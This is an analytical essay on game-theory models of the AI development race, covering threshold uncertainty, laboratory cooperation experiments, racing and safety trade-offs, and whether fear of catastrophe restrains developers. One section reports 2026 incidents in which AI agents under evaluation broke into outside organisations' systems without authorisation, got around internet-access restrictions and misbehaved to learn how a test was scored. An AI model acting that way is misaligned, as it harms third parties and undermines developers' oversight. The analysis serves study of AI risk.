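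Going slowly doesn't help either. Moving from 0 to 50 has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold whether the users do it in one step or in five. Diekert shows that if going further is worthwhile at all, it is best to do it immediately, to enjoy the gains sooner, and then stop for good. By this reasoning, releasing AI systems gradually makes a developer safer only if the developer learns something along the way besides the fact that it has survived. However, Diekert finds that small steps make sense if a small overshoot of the threshold does sufficiently less damage than a large one.

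When several users share the reservoir, they usually take too large a gamble, because each keeps the immediate gain from its own extra consumption while all of them bear the risk. Everyone also learns from a successful gamble that a higher level is safe. Users ignore this benefit to the others, which makes them somewhat less bold, but usually not enough to offset the first effect. The table gives results for a case where 40 units are known to be safe, the discount factor is 0.9 and every unit is worth the same.

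| Number of users | Total consumption they move to | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22% |
| 2 | 57 | 28% |
| 5 | 67 | 44% |

If 61 units were already known to be safe, none of these groups would go any further. Users with more to lose are more careful, like the profitable developer in the earlier example. But this is the cautious equilibrium, and there is always another in which everyone takes as much as possible at once, since holding back is pointless if the others will not.

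In Diekert's model, users can stay safe by going no further. He criticises models in which catastrophe eventually comes whatever the players do, as it does in Heijnen and Dam's. Which kind of model suits AI depends on whether developers would be safe if they all stopped at their present systems. They might not be, because a system already in use could still turn out to be dangerous.

### Why it matters whether the threshold is known

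In other cases the players are heading for the threshold and must give something up to avoid it, as countries must cut their emissions to stay below a dangerous level of warming. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that their prospects depend on whether they know where the threshold is. If they do, and the catastrophe is much worse than the cost of avoiding it, they are in a stag hunt. Each country will do its share if it expects the rest to do theirs, because falling short would bring the catastrophe on itself too. If the threshold's location is uncertain, each contribution only slightly improves everyone's odds, and the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect.

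Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the argument on 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten more costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group contributed too few, everyone lost about €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding.

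Suppose the group needs 150 chips and the other nine players have contributed 135. The tenth player's 15 chips cost €6 and save her from losing €15, so she contributes them. Now suppose the group might need any number from 100 to 200. Within that range, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to her. With the €0.05 that every chip pays her, she gets €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group.

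There were ten groups in each of four versions of the game:

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average number of chips per group | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (150 chips needed, €15 loss) | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 156 | 98% |
| Threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 | 25% |

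The groups that did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others, about 166 chips on average compared with about 150, but then contributed only half as many. For 16 of these 20 groups, catastrophe was certain whatever threshold the computer drew, and for the other four its probability was at least 80%. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing everything, one player had contributed far less than they had pledged. A known threshold gives everyone a reason to cooperate, but one member can still cause a group with no margin for error to fail.

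Being able to talk also seems to matter. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an earlier experiment with groups of six. Each player had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account held less than €120 at the end, each player had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. If everyone had paid €2 every round, each player would have kept €20 for certain, compared with an average of €4 if nobody had paid anything. Only five of the ten groups reached the target, even though they knew exactly what it was. Barrett thinks the main reason is almost surely that the players were not allowed to communicate. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that the groups that failed could learn to do better by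 playing again, which would be impossible after a terminal failure.

### How precise a warning has to be

If an unknown threshold is the problem, narrowing the range in which it could lie should help. Barrett and Dannenberg's second study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), varied that range. The narrower the range, the more each chip reduces the chance of catastrophe. With these payoffs, a €1 chip is worth the money to the player who contributes it only if the range is less than about 15.8 chips wide, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of a chip.

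| Possible thresholds | Benefit of one more €1 chip to the player who contributes it | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Decides the outcome | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, where the theory says it should. The share of players who kept their pledges also fell, from 98% in the first row to 80%, 55%, 46% and finally 18%. (The figures in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so they should not count as a replication.)

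These groups played a single round and knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was. A real warning would arrive partway through, perhaps after cooperation had already broken down. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested such a warning with 240 people in groups of six. They played Milinski's ten-round game with dollars in place of euros, but could exchange proposals and pledges. In three of the four versions, the players at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. In two of those, an unexpected warning before the sixth round narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132.

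The narrower warning increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. The wider one did not have this effect. A warning can also come too late. A group that had contributed nothing in the first five rounds could contribute at most $120 in the last five, which would not guarantee safety even after the narrower warning. Hurlstone and colleagues note a more hopeful result from earlier research, that people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

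Diekert argues that the contrast between known and unknown thresholds is less sharp when the game continues over time, because players who have found a safe level can agree to stay there. However, he cites an experiment in which players failed to settle on the cautious outcome, possibly because they could not communicate. The AI race has elements of both problems. Agreeing not to go beyond today's systems would be like leaving the reservoir at its present level, while doing enough safety work before the next system is more like contributing chips towards an unknown target. If nobody knows how much safety work is enough, each developer can tell itself that a little more work by its own staff would hardly change the odds.

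### Small failures as warnings

A developer can learn much more from a small failure than from a clean record. Suppose again that it puts the chance that its systems are dangerous at 50%. It expects dangerous systems to cause a visible but survivable accident in 40% of steps, and safe ones in 5%. A single accident then raises its estimate to 89%. The developer would also learn from having no accidents, since dangerous systems would probably cause one within five steps. Five quiet steps would lower its estimate from 50% to about 9%.

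In July 2026, two leading developers disclosed failures of this kind. OpenAI found that AI agents it was evaluating had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Neither company had authorised what its agents did, and both were still able to change course.

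Both paused some of their work. Anthropic said in a post of 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after that run restarted, it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause on training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for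 release in October.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, claims that such "warning shots" will not deter developers from racing. In his model, a shared catastrophe hurts a developer whether it races or waits, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision, while the prize for coming first still does. Tan also holds that smaller disasters and existential ones have the same underlying cause, misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from those of the people who built it. If he is right about both, developers could learn from an accident exactly how much danger they are in and still have reason to keep racing.

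The pauses are some evidence against a strong version of this claim, because each company gave up time that its rivals could use. But the first round of pauses was partial, lasted only weeks and did not change the prize for being first. OpenAI's second pause has no fixed end and is harder to reconcile with Tan's view, although it followed another failure at the same company and so provides little evidence of what a rival would do. A simpler explanation for all the pauses is that breaking into another organisation's systems exposes the developer responsible to lawsuits, regulators and angry customers. Those consequences fall mainly on that developer, and Tan agrees that such private consequences can deter. A company might therefore pause after an accident that embarrasses it and still take a risk that it shares with everyone else.

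### Do small failures resemble the large one?

Developers also learn more from an accident if it has the same causes as the failure they fear. The 2026 incidents resembled a loss of control in some ways, since agents did things nobody had authorised and their developers had failed to prevent. But METR judged that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how their test would be scored. An agent that misbehaves to do well on a test may be showing an early form of a more dangerous tendency, or it may have a narrower fault that better-designed tests would remove. These explanations call for different repairs, and developers cannot tell from the incident alone which is right.

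Survivable accidents are also an unrepresentative sample, because they include only the failures that people could stop. A terminal failure would require a system that could evade or overpower its developers, and a weaker system that gets caught may reveal little about how a stronger one would behave. Likewise, cosmic-ray collisions are reassuring only if they resemble an accelerator's collisions in the ways that affect safety.

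An accident also doesn't show how close the threshold is. It can convince developers that a danger exists, but the players in the experiments already knew that, and most groups still failed unless they knew fairly precisely how much they had to do. In their 2014 study, Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signals of a climate tipping point may not appear, may be false alarms, or may come with little time left to act. The same could be true of accidents at AI companies. Developers might also draw different conclusions from the same accident, and a rival that hadn't had one might blame the other company's carelessness.

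Repairs can make the evidence misleading. Suppose the developer whose estimate rose to 89% after an accident changes its training so that visible accidents become rare, without removing the underlying danger. Five steps then pass without an accident. If the developer still believes that dangerous systems cause accidents in 40% of steps, it will lower its estimate to about 45%. But if the repair has cut that rate to 5%, the same as for safe systems, the five steps are no evidence either way and the estimate should still be 89%. To know which accident rate to use, the developer has to find out whether the repair removed the cause of the accident or only its visible effects.

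## Why do developers in a one-shot race cut safety?

Developers might take a risk to come first even if they knew exactly how large the risk was. The simplest models of the AI race therefore leave out learning and repetition. In these models, each developer decides once how careful to be, one of them wins, and its system either works or causes a disaster.

### How the runner-up makes the leader careless

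Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI then works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The payoffs are:

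- 1 for the winner if its AI works
- 1 − e for each of the other teams in that case
- 0 for every team if there is a disaster

The letter e stands for enmity, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hatred. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), who extend the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that it can also be high because the technology would give the winner so much power. Even bitter enemies would cut few corners to be first with a slightly better fighter jet, because it would add little to the winner's power.

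Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses the safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, because that is the probability that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if

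(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to **s ≤ Δ/e**

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. To win, the second team would then have to choose a safety level just below 0.2, which would be worth just under 0.2 to it. It does slightly better by letting the leader win, because that is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with just under 0.4, and it would prefer that to the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win.

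The teams might cut safety gradually. If both start out completely safe, the second team can take the lead by cutting its safety level to just below 0.8. The leader then cuts a little to get back in front, and they keep undercutting each other until the leader is at 0.4 and the second team at 0.2. Their payoffs are then 0.4 and 0.2, compared with 1 and 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe, so both would gain from an agreement they could enforce. With enmity of 1, only the leader would gain, because the second team gets nothing from a rival's success, however safe. The second team therefore has no reason to agree to anything that leaves it second.

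### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, teams tend to differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins, but when μ is small, it often decides the race. The table uses their formulas to show how likely a disaster is in a few cases, depending on what the teams know.

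| μ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely whatever the teams know, and adding teams usually does too. If capabilities are public, adding teams raises the risk because it tends to shrink the best team's lead. With μ at 1, the average lead is 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five. The exception is in the last two rows, where each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then cut more corners when they have more rivals, but a weak team is also less likely to win. If capability matters enough, the second effect is slightly larger, so adding teams slightly lowers the risk.

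The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. In the first row, suppose that both teams are completely safe. If one of them lowers its safety level by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one point more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by the same amount. It therefore gains nothing by being less safe. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by lowering its safety level, because it would rarely have won anyway. In the same race with private information, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6.

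If the teams also know their rivals' capabilities, a team that is far behind gives up on winning, which lets the leader be careful. But a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety however capable it is. In the first row, the first effect is stronger, and making capabilities public reduces the danger from 56% to 42%. With μ at 4, the second effect is stronger. Under private information, the winner then takes risks only if both teams have a capability below 1.5, which happens in 14% of races. Under public information, it takes risks whenever the second team is within 0.5 of it, which happens in 23% of races with two teams and 49% with five.

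Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the more the teams know, the greater the danger. Their formulas only partly support this, as the first row shows. They are right that knowing nothing is safest, but developers can hardly forget what they know about themselves. The practical question is whether developers should reveal their capabilities to each other, and in the model, that depends on numbers nobody has measured.

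### When the better team might lose

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Research isn't that predictable. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the rest of the set-up, with two states in place of several teams, but let luck play a part. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning whatever it does. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5, and 88% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the model becomes the two-team version of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

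More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small shortcut raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether states should reveal their capabilities. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. Two states that know they are close have about even chances, and in a decisive race that is when a shortcut makes the most difference. If luck matters more, shortcuts help them much less, so both become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond less to such a change, because they expect the typical gap to be wider.

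Openness may do little harm in this example. When m is infinite, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give almost exactly the same chance of disaster, about 49%, whether capabilities are public or private. The case for secrecy therefore looks weak unless a race is both very decisive and quite different from this one in other ways.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with races from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own because it believed it was behind. They suggest that the United States might not have done so if the Soviet Union had been able to prove its claims, because it would have seen that the race was lost. In the space race, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead, and it sped up. The missile race fits the model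 less well than the space race does. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, so fear of being behind cannot explain why it had built more than a thousand by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose both cases to illustrate the model, so they are not a test of it.

All of this concerns what rivals know about each other's capabilities at the start. Developers who can see what a rival does over time, however, can make their own restraint depend on the rival's behavior.

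### Speed and safety from the same budget

The developers in these models give up speed to be safe, but their resources are not limited. Real companies have a limited number of researchers and chips, and those that work on safety cannot also work on making a system more capable. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this trade-off. Firms compete to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which slows it down but makes "doom" less likely if it reaches AGI.

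The more firms share a given pool of resources, the more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it does. Armstrong and colleagues also mostly find that more teams increase the danger, but in their model this is because extra teams make a close finish more likely.

With enough firms, the danger becomes so great that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there first. Firms still race because each one suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win, Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

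An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that being first with a safe AGI is worth 10 and that doom costs every firm 20, whoever causes it. If only a few firms compete, they might spend enough on safety to keep the risk of doom at 20%. Reaching AGI is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If competition pushes the risk up to 40%, it is worth 6 − 8 = −2, and a firm that had the field to itself at that level of risk would rather not build AGI at all. But suppose that four others are already racing. If the firm stays out, it can expect to lose 8. If it joins and has a one in five chance of being first, it can expect 0.2 × 6 − 8 = −6.8. That is a bad result, but not as bad as −8, so the firm joins. (For simplicity, this assumes that one more firm changes neither the risk nor the date.)

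The critical market size is the number of firms at which the value of reaching AGI crosses zero. In the example, that happens when the risk of doom reaches one in three. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no such point because its worst possible payoff is 0, so winning can't have negative value. Tan models the race as an investment decision under uncertainty and also finds conditions under which firms race for a prize with a negative expected value. He calls these conditions the "suicide region".

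UChicago Harris suggests that this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation, yet still spend billions of dollars building it. A firm that would prefer everyone to slow down, but would lose by slowing down alone, should welcome a rule that binds all firms. This explanation is plausible, but a company might also behave this way because it believes it is more careful than its rivals, or because it expects regulation to hurt them more. The model shows that the warnings and the spending are compatible, but not why any particular company does both.

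Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical market size, but more dangerous if the number is above it. A likely reason is that below the critical size, the prize is worth protecting, so a firm spends much of any extra money on safety. Above that size, a firm is mostly trying to avoid bearing the risk with no chance of the prize, and it has even less reason to wait if its rivals also have more money and will reach AGI sooner. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with two or three firms, by leaving them too little to spend on safety, but safer in a crowded one. Even with few firms, though, more resources leave everyone else less time to prepare, because AGI arrives sooner.

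Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fewer competitors, or a cautious publicly funded one, can improve the outcome in some circumstances. So can a firm that commits itself to moving more slowly, provided that its rivals believe it, because they then have less reason to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the remedies are similar: teams can merge, share technology or agree on common aims, all of which reduce either enmity or the number of rivals. (*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses that model to study whether firms could do this by promising to share their profits.)

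### If the race is not one decision with one winner

Developers can change their safety level as the race goes on, and the race itself may change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing what they knew about fission. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast fairly well what building a bomb would require. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a race becoming more decisive, and therefore more dangerous, as it went on. If AI follows the same course, a one-shot model, in which developers choose a safety level only once, would describe the end of the race better than the years before it, and developers that were careful early on might become less so.

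Whether developers can stop also matters. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm decides when to stop improving its technology. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rivals' does, but every advance of the frontier adds to a danger they all share. If that danger is large enough compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the others do. This is a stag hunt, so reassuring firms that the others will stop can work. When developers make only a single choice of safety level, this kind of reassurance isn't possible, because nobody can wait to see whether the others have stopped.

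Even the idea that a large lead is safe depends on the one-shot set-up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model and in Armstrong and colleagues', a known wide gap makes the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it less risky. A state that is behind waits until it has caught up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. But when enmity is high, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that research.

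The assumption that one developer takes the whole prize may also be wrong. An analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, contrasts two views of what an early lead in AGI would be worth. In the first, rivals invest, imitate and eventually catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, while in the second, AGI is different enough for the leader to stay ahead permanently. If the first view is right, a developer loses less by coming second, so enmity in the model's sense is lower. A developer with a lead of 0.2 would be completely safe if its rival could expect to get 80% of the value of winning by coming second.

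But a race with several survivors also has several sources of danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which the loser's tests can cause the disaster too, so overall safety is an average of the two states' levels. This makes both states less careful, because part of the benefit of a state's precautions now comes when its rival wins, and the state does not value that part. If each state's safety counts equally, enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows its own capability, they may choose only half as much safety as when only the winner's counts. Having more than one winner could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether developers are more affected by losing being less bad or by the chance that a rival's system causes the disaster anyway.

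Finally, safety work does not always slow a developer down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that it is often hard to separate from making a better product. A company that wants customers has to stop its system from making serious mistakes, so competition should encourage a good deal of safety work against ordinary accidents. But the article also argues that AI companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, and it cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. If so, the models' assumption that safety slows developers down is wrong for much of what companies call safety but roughly right for precautions against a terminal failure, because customers would not notice that those precautions were missing until it was too late.

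*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to release AI too early, especially when their systems are technologically similar, but can also lead them to hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Holding back is attractive when the firm would survive a rival's accident, but it offers much less protection against a failure that would end the race for everyone, because the firm that waited would be hit too.

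## Does fear of a shared catastrophe restrain the race?

A catastrophe that would hit every developer equally hard, whether it races or waits, may not give any of them a reason to wait. Researchers who have modelled the question disagree. Some find that once the danger is large enough, a developer does better to hold back if it can count on its rivals to do the same. Others find that the size of the danger does not affect the decision. They reach different results because they make different assumptions, mainly about what happens if one developer waits.

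### When doom is bad enough

The simplest version of the first answer comes from an online essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The payoffs are:

- W for a side that wins the race and keeps control of its system
- −W for the other side in that case, because the winner takes that much from it
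- D, a large negative number, for both sides if the winner loses control ("doom")
- 0 for both sides if neither builds

Let q be the chance that the winner loses control. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win, so the possible gain and loss cancel out, leaving only the danger of doom. The table shows A's expected payoffs when W is 10 and D is −90.

| Chance of doom (q) | Neither builds | Only A builds | Only B builds | Both build |
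|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 |

At 5% this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20% it is a stag hunt, because A no longer gains by building if B holds off. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W − q|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss from doom, and this is less than 0 when

**q > W / (W + |D|)**

The threshold is a 10% chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

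The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had argued that nuclear deterrence does not carry over to AI because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, while building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. Ash concluded that fear would hold the two sides back only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". By the formula, that threshold is right only for someone who thinks doom is about as bad as winning is good. According to the essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, have both put the chance at 10% or more. Those estimates alone do not show which game they are in, since that also depends on how they weigh doom against winning.

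In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also classify a race between states as a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". They think such a race would be so dangerous that each state should strongly prefer mutual restraint, but add that their analysis holds even if the preference is mild. A mild preference does make mutual restraint an equilibrium, but a state with only a mild preference needs to be very sure that its rival will hold back before it risks doing the same.

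### Four possible worlds

The two sides in the essay are equally capable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state be ahead of the other. Each state either races or pauses, and the outcome depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, which is 0 if the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
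- The cost of losing control, C, measured against the value of a safe win. A C of 2 means that the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ. The larger it is, the less a lead in capability decides who wins.

A state that pauses is completely safe but slower. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If its rival is pausing, a state should pause as well when

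C ≥ (winner's advantage / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1

With two level states, a winner's advantage of 1 and σ at 0.1, this comes to about 1.6. A second condition, which has a higher threshold at this setting, determines when a state should pause even though its rival is racing. Together, the two conditions give four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause. In Subversion, the state in front pauses while the one behind races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table uses Roussel and colleagues' formulas to show which values of C lead to each world.

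| Capability gap (Δ) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A race is hardest to avoid when one state is slightly behind, rather than when the two are exactly level. The state behind then has the most to gain from cutting corners, and the leader is too close to ignore it. With a wider gap, the leader has room to pause, but the other state may take advantage of the pause.

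More uncertainty (σ) or a smaller advantage for the winner makes pausing easier. When the states are evenly matched, raising σ to 0.2 or cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one of the states always wins, so σ works more like the luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

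For the same reason, the paper's "moratorium" is closer to a slow race without danger. Two evenly matched states that pause still have a 50% chance each of winning, and the winner's system is sure to be safe. This makes pausing more attractive than in the essay, where nobody gets anything if both sides pause. At a 15% risk, the essay's formula requires doom to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times here.

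The 15% is also a loose estimate. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. These surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not about how much more dangerous racing is than pausing. But the result doesn't depend heavily on the number. At 5%, the threshold for level states rises to 2.9, which is still low for a catastrophe that might kill everyone.

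### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan models a later moment, when either of two countries could deploy AGI and each has to decide whether to go first. Call the first to deploy the leader and the other the follower. AGI is worth V, and deploying it costs the leader a sunk cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value (not to be confused with the sucker's payoff). Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each country D. The expected payoffs are:

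Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each country wants to deploy first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is (1 − S)πV − I on one side and SπV on the other, and they are equal when

**V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)**

Once AGI is worth more than this threshold, each country would rather deploy it than let the other do so. Tan calls the absence of D from the formula the cancellation effect.

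Suppose that deploying costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets no benefit. The countries race to deploy if AGI is worth more than 12.5. If it is worth 20 and each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the leader can expect to lose 14 but deploys anyway, because the follower can expect to lose 20.

A country that had no rival and could simply leave AGI alone would deploy only if its expected payoff was above zero, which requires

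V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan's "suicide region", in which countries race at an expected loss, lies between the two thresholds.

| Cost of the catastrophe to each country | Countries race to deploy if AGI is worth more than | Deploying has a positive expected value if AGI is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse because its upper edge rises while its lower edge stays where it is. This means that in more of the cases where the countries deploy, they would have been better off if nobody had. A worse catastrophe does not make them more willing to deploy, since they do so above 12.5 in every row.

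Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so waiting gives it roughly 0 instead of a share in a catastrophe. Its threshold for striking therefore does depend on D. With the numbers above and D = 100, the threshold would be 37.5 instead of 12.5.

### What happens if one developer waits

In a winner-takes-all race, the threshold for a nuclear strike is the same as the threshold for deploying AGI without a rival. If the sunk cost is also zero, deployment is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below V/(V + D). This is the essay's stag-hunt threshold in different notation, so the two camps use the same arithmetic. But Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy, while the essay compares building with nobody building.

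The essay's model contains both cases. With W still at 10, the next table shows how much A gains by building instead of holding off, depending on what B does.

| Chance of doom | Payoff from doom | A's gain from building if B holds off | A's gain from building if B builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −90 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 20% | −90 | −10 | 8 |
| 20% | −900 | −172 | 8 |

If developer B holds off, developer A's decision determines whether there is any danger, so the full harm of a catastrophe weighs against building. If B builds, the danger exists whatever A does, so making the catastrophe ten times worse does not change A's decision.

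A real developer would not know what its rival was going to do. If A thinks that B will hold off with probability a, A should hold off too when

a ≥ (1 − q)W / (q|D|)

With D at −90 and a 10% chance of doom, A has to be certain that B will show restraint. At 15% A needs to be 63% confident, at 20% about 44%, and at 30% about 26%. So fear both turns the game into a stag hunt and reduces the trust that the stag hunt requires. When the chance of doom is about 18%, the necessary confidence falls to 50% and restraint becomes risk dominant, the condition under which the laboratory players cooperated much more often.

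The same formula shows how much Tan's result depends on certainty that B will deploy. If B is sure to deploy, no catastrophe is large enough to stop A, but if there is even a 5% chance that B will hold off, a large enough catastrophe would stop A. With that 5% chance and a 20% chance of doom, the catastrophe would have to be 80 times as bad as winning is good. That is a high threshold, but human extinction might meet it.

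Fear of losing, by contrast, encourages racing. The essay points out that the stag-hunt threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because nobody loses the race if both sides hold off. But the worse losing is, the more confident A must be that B will hold off. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is still 10%, but at a 20% chance of doom A needs to be 62% sure that B will hold off, instead of 44%.

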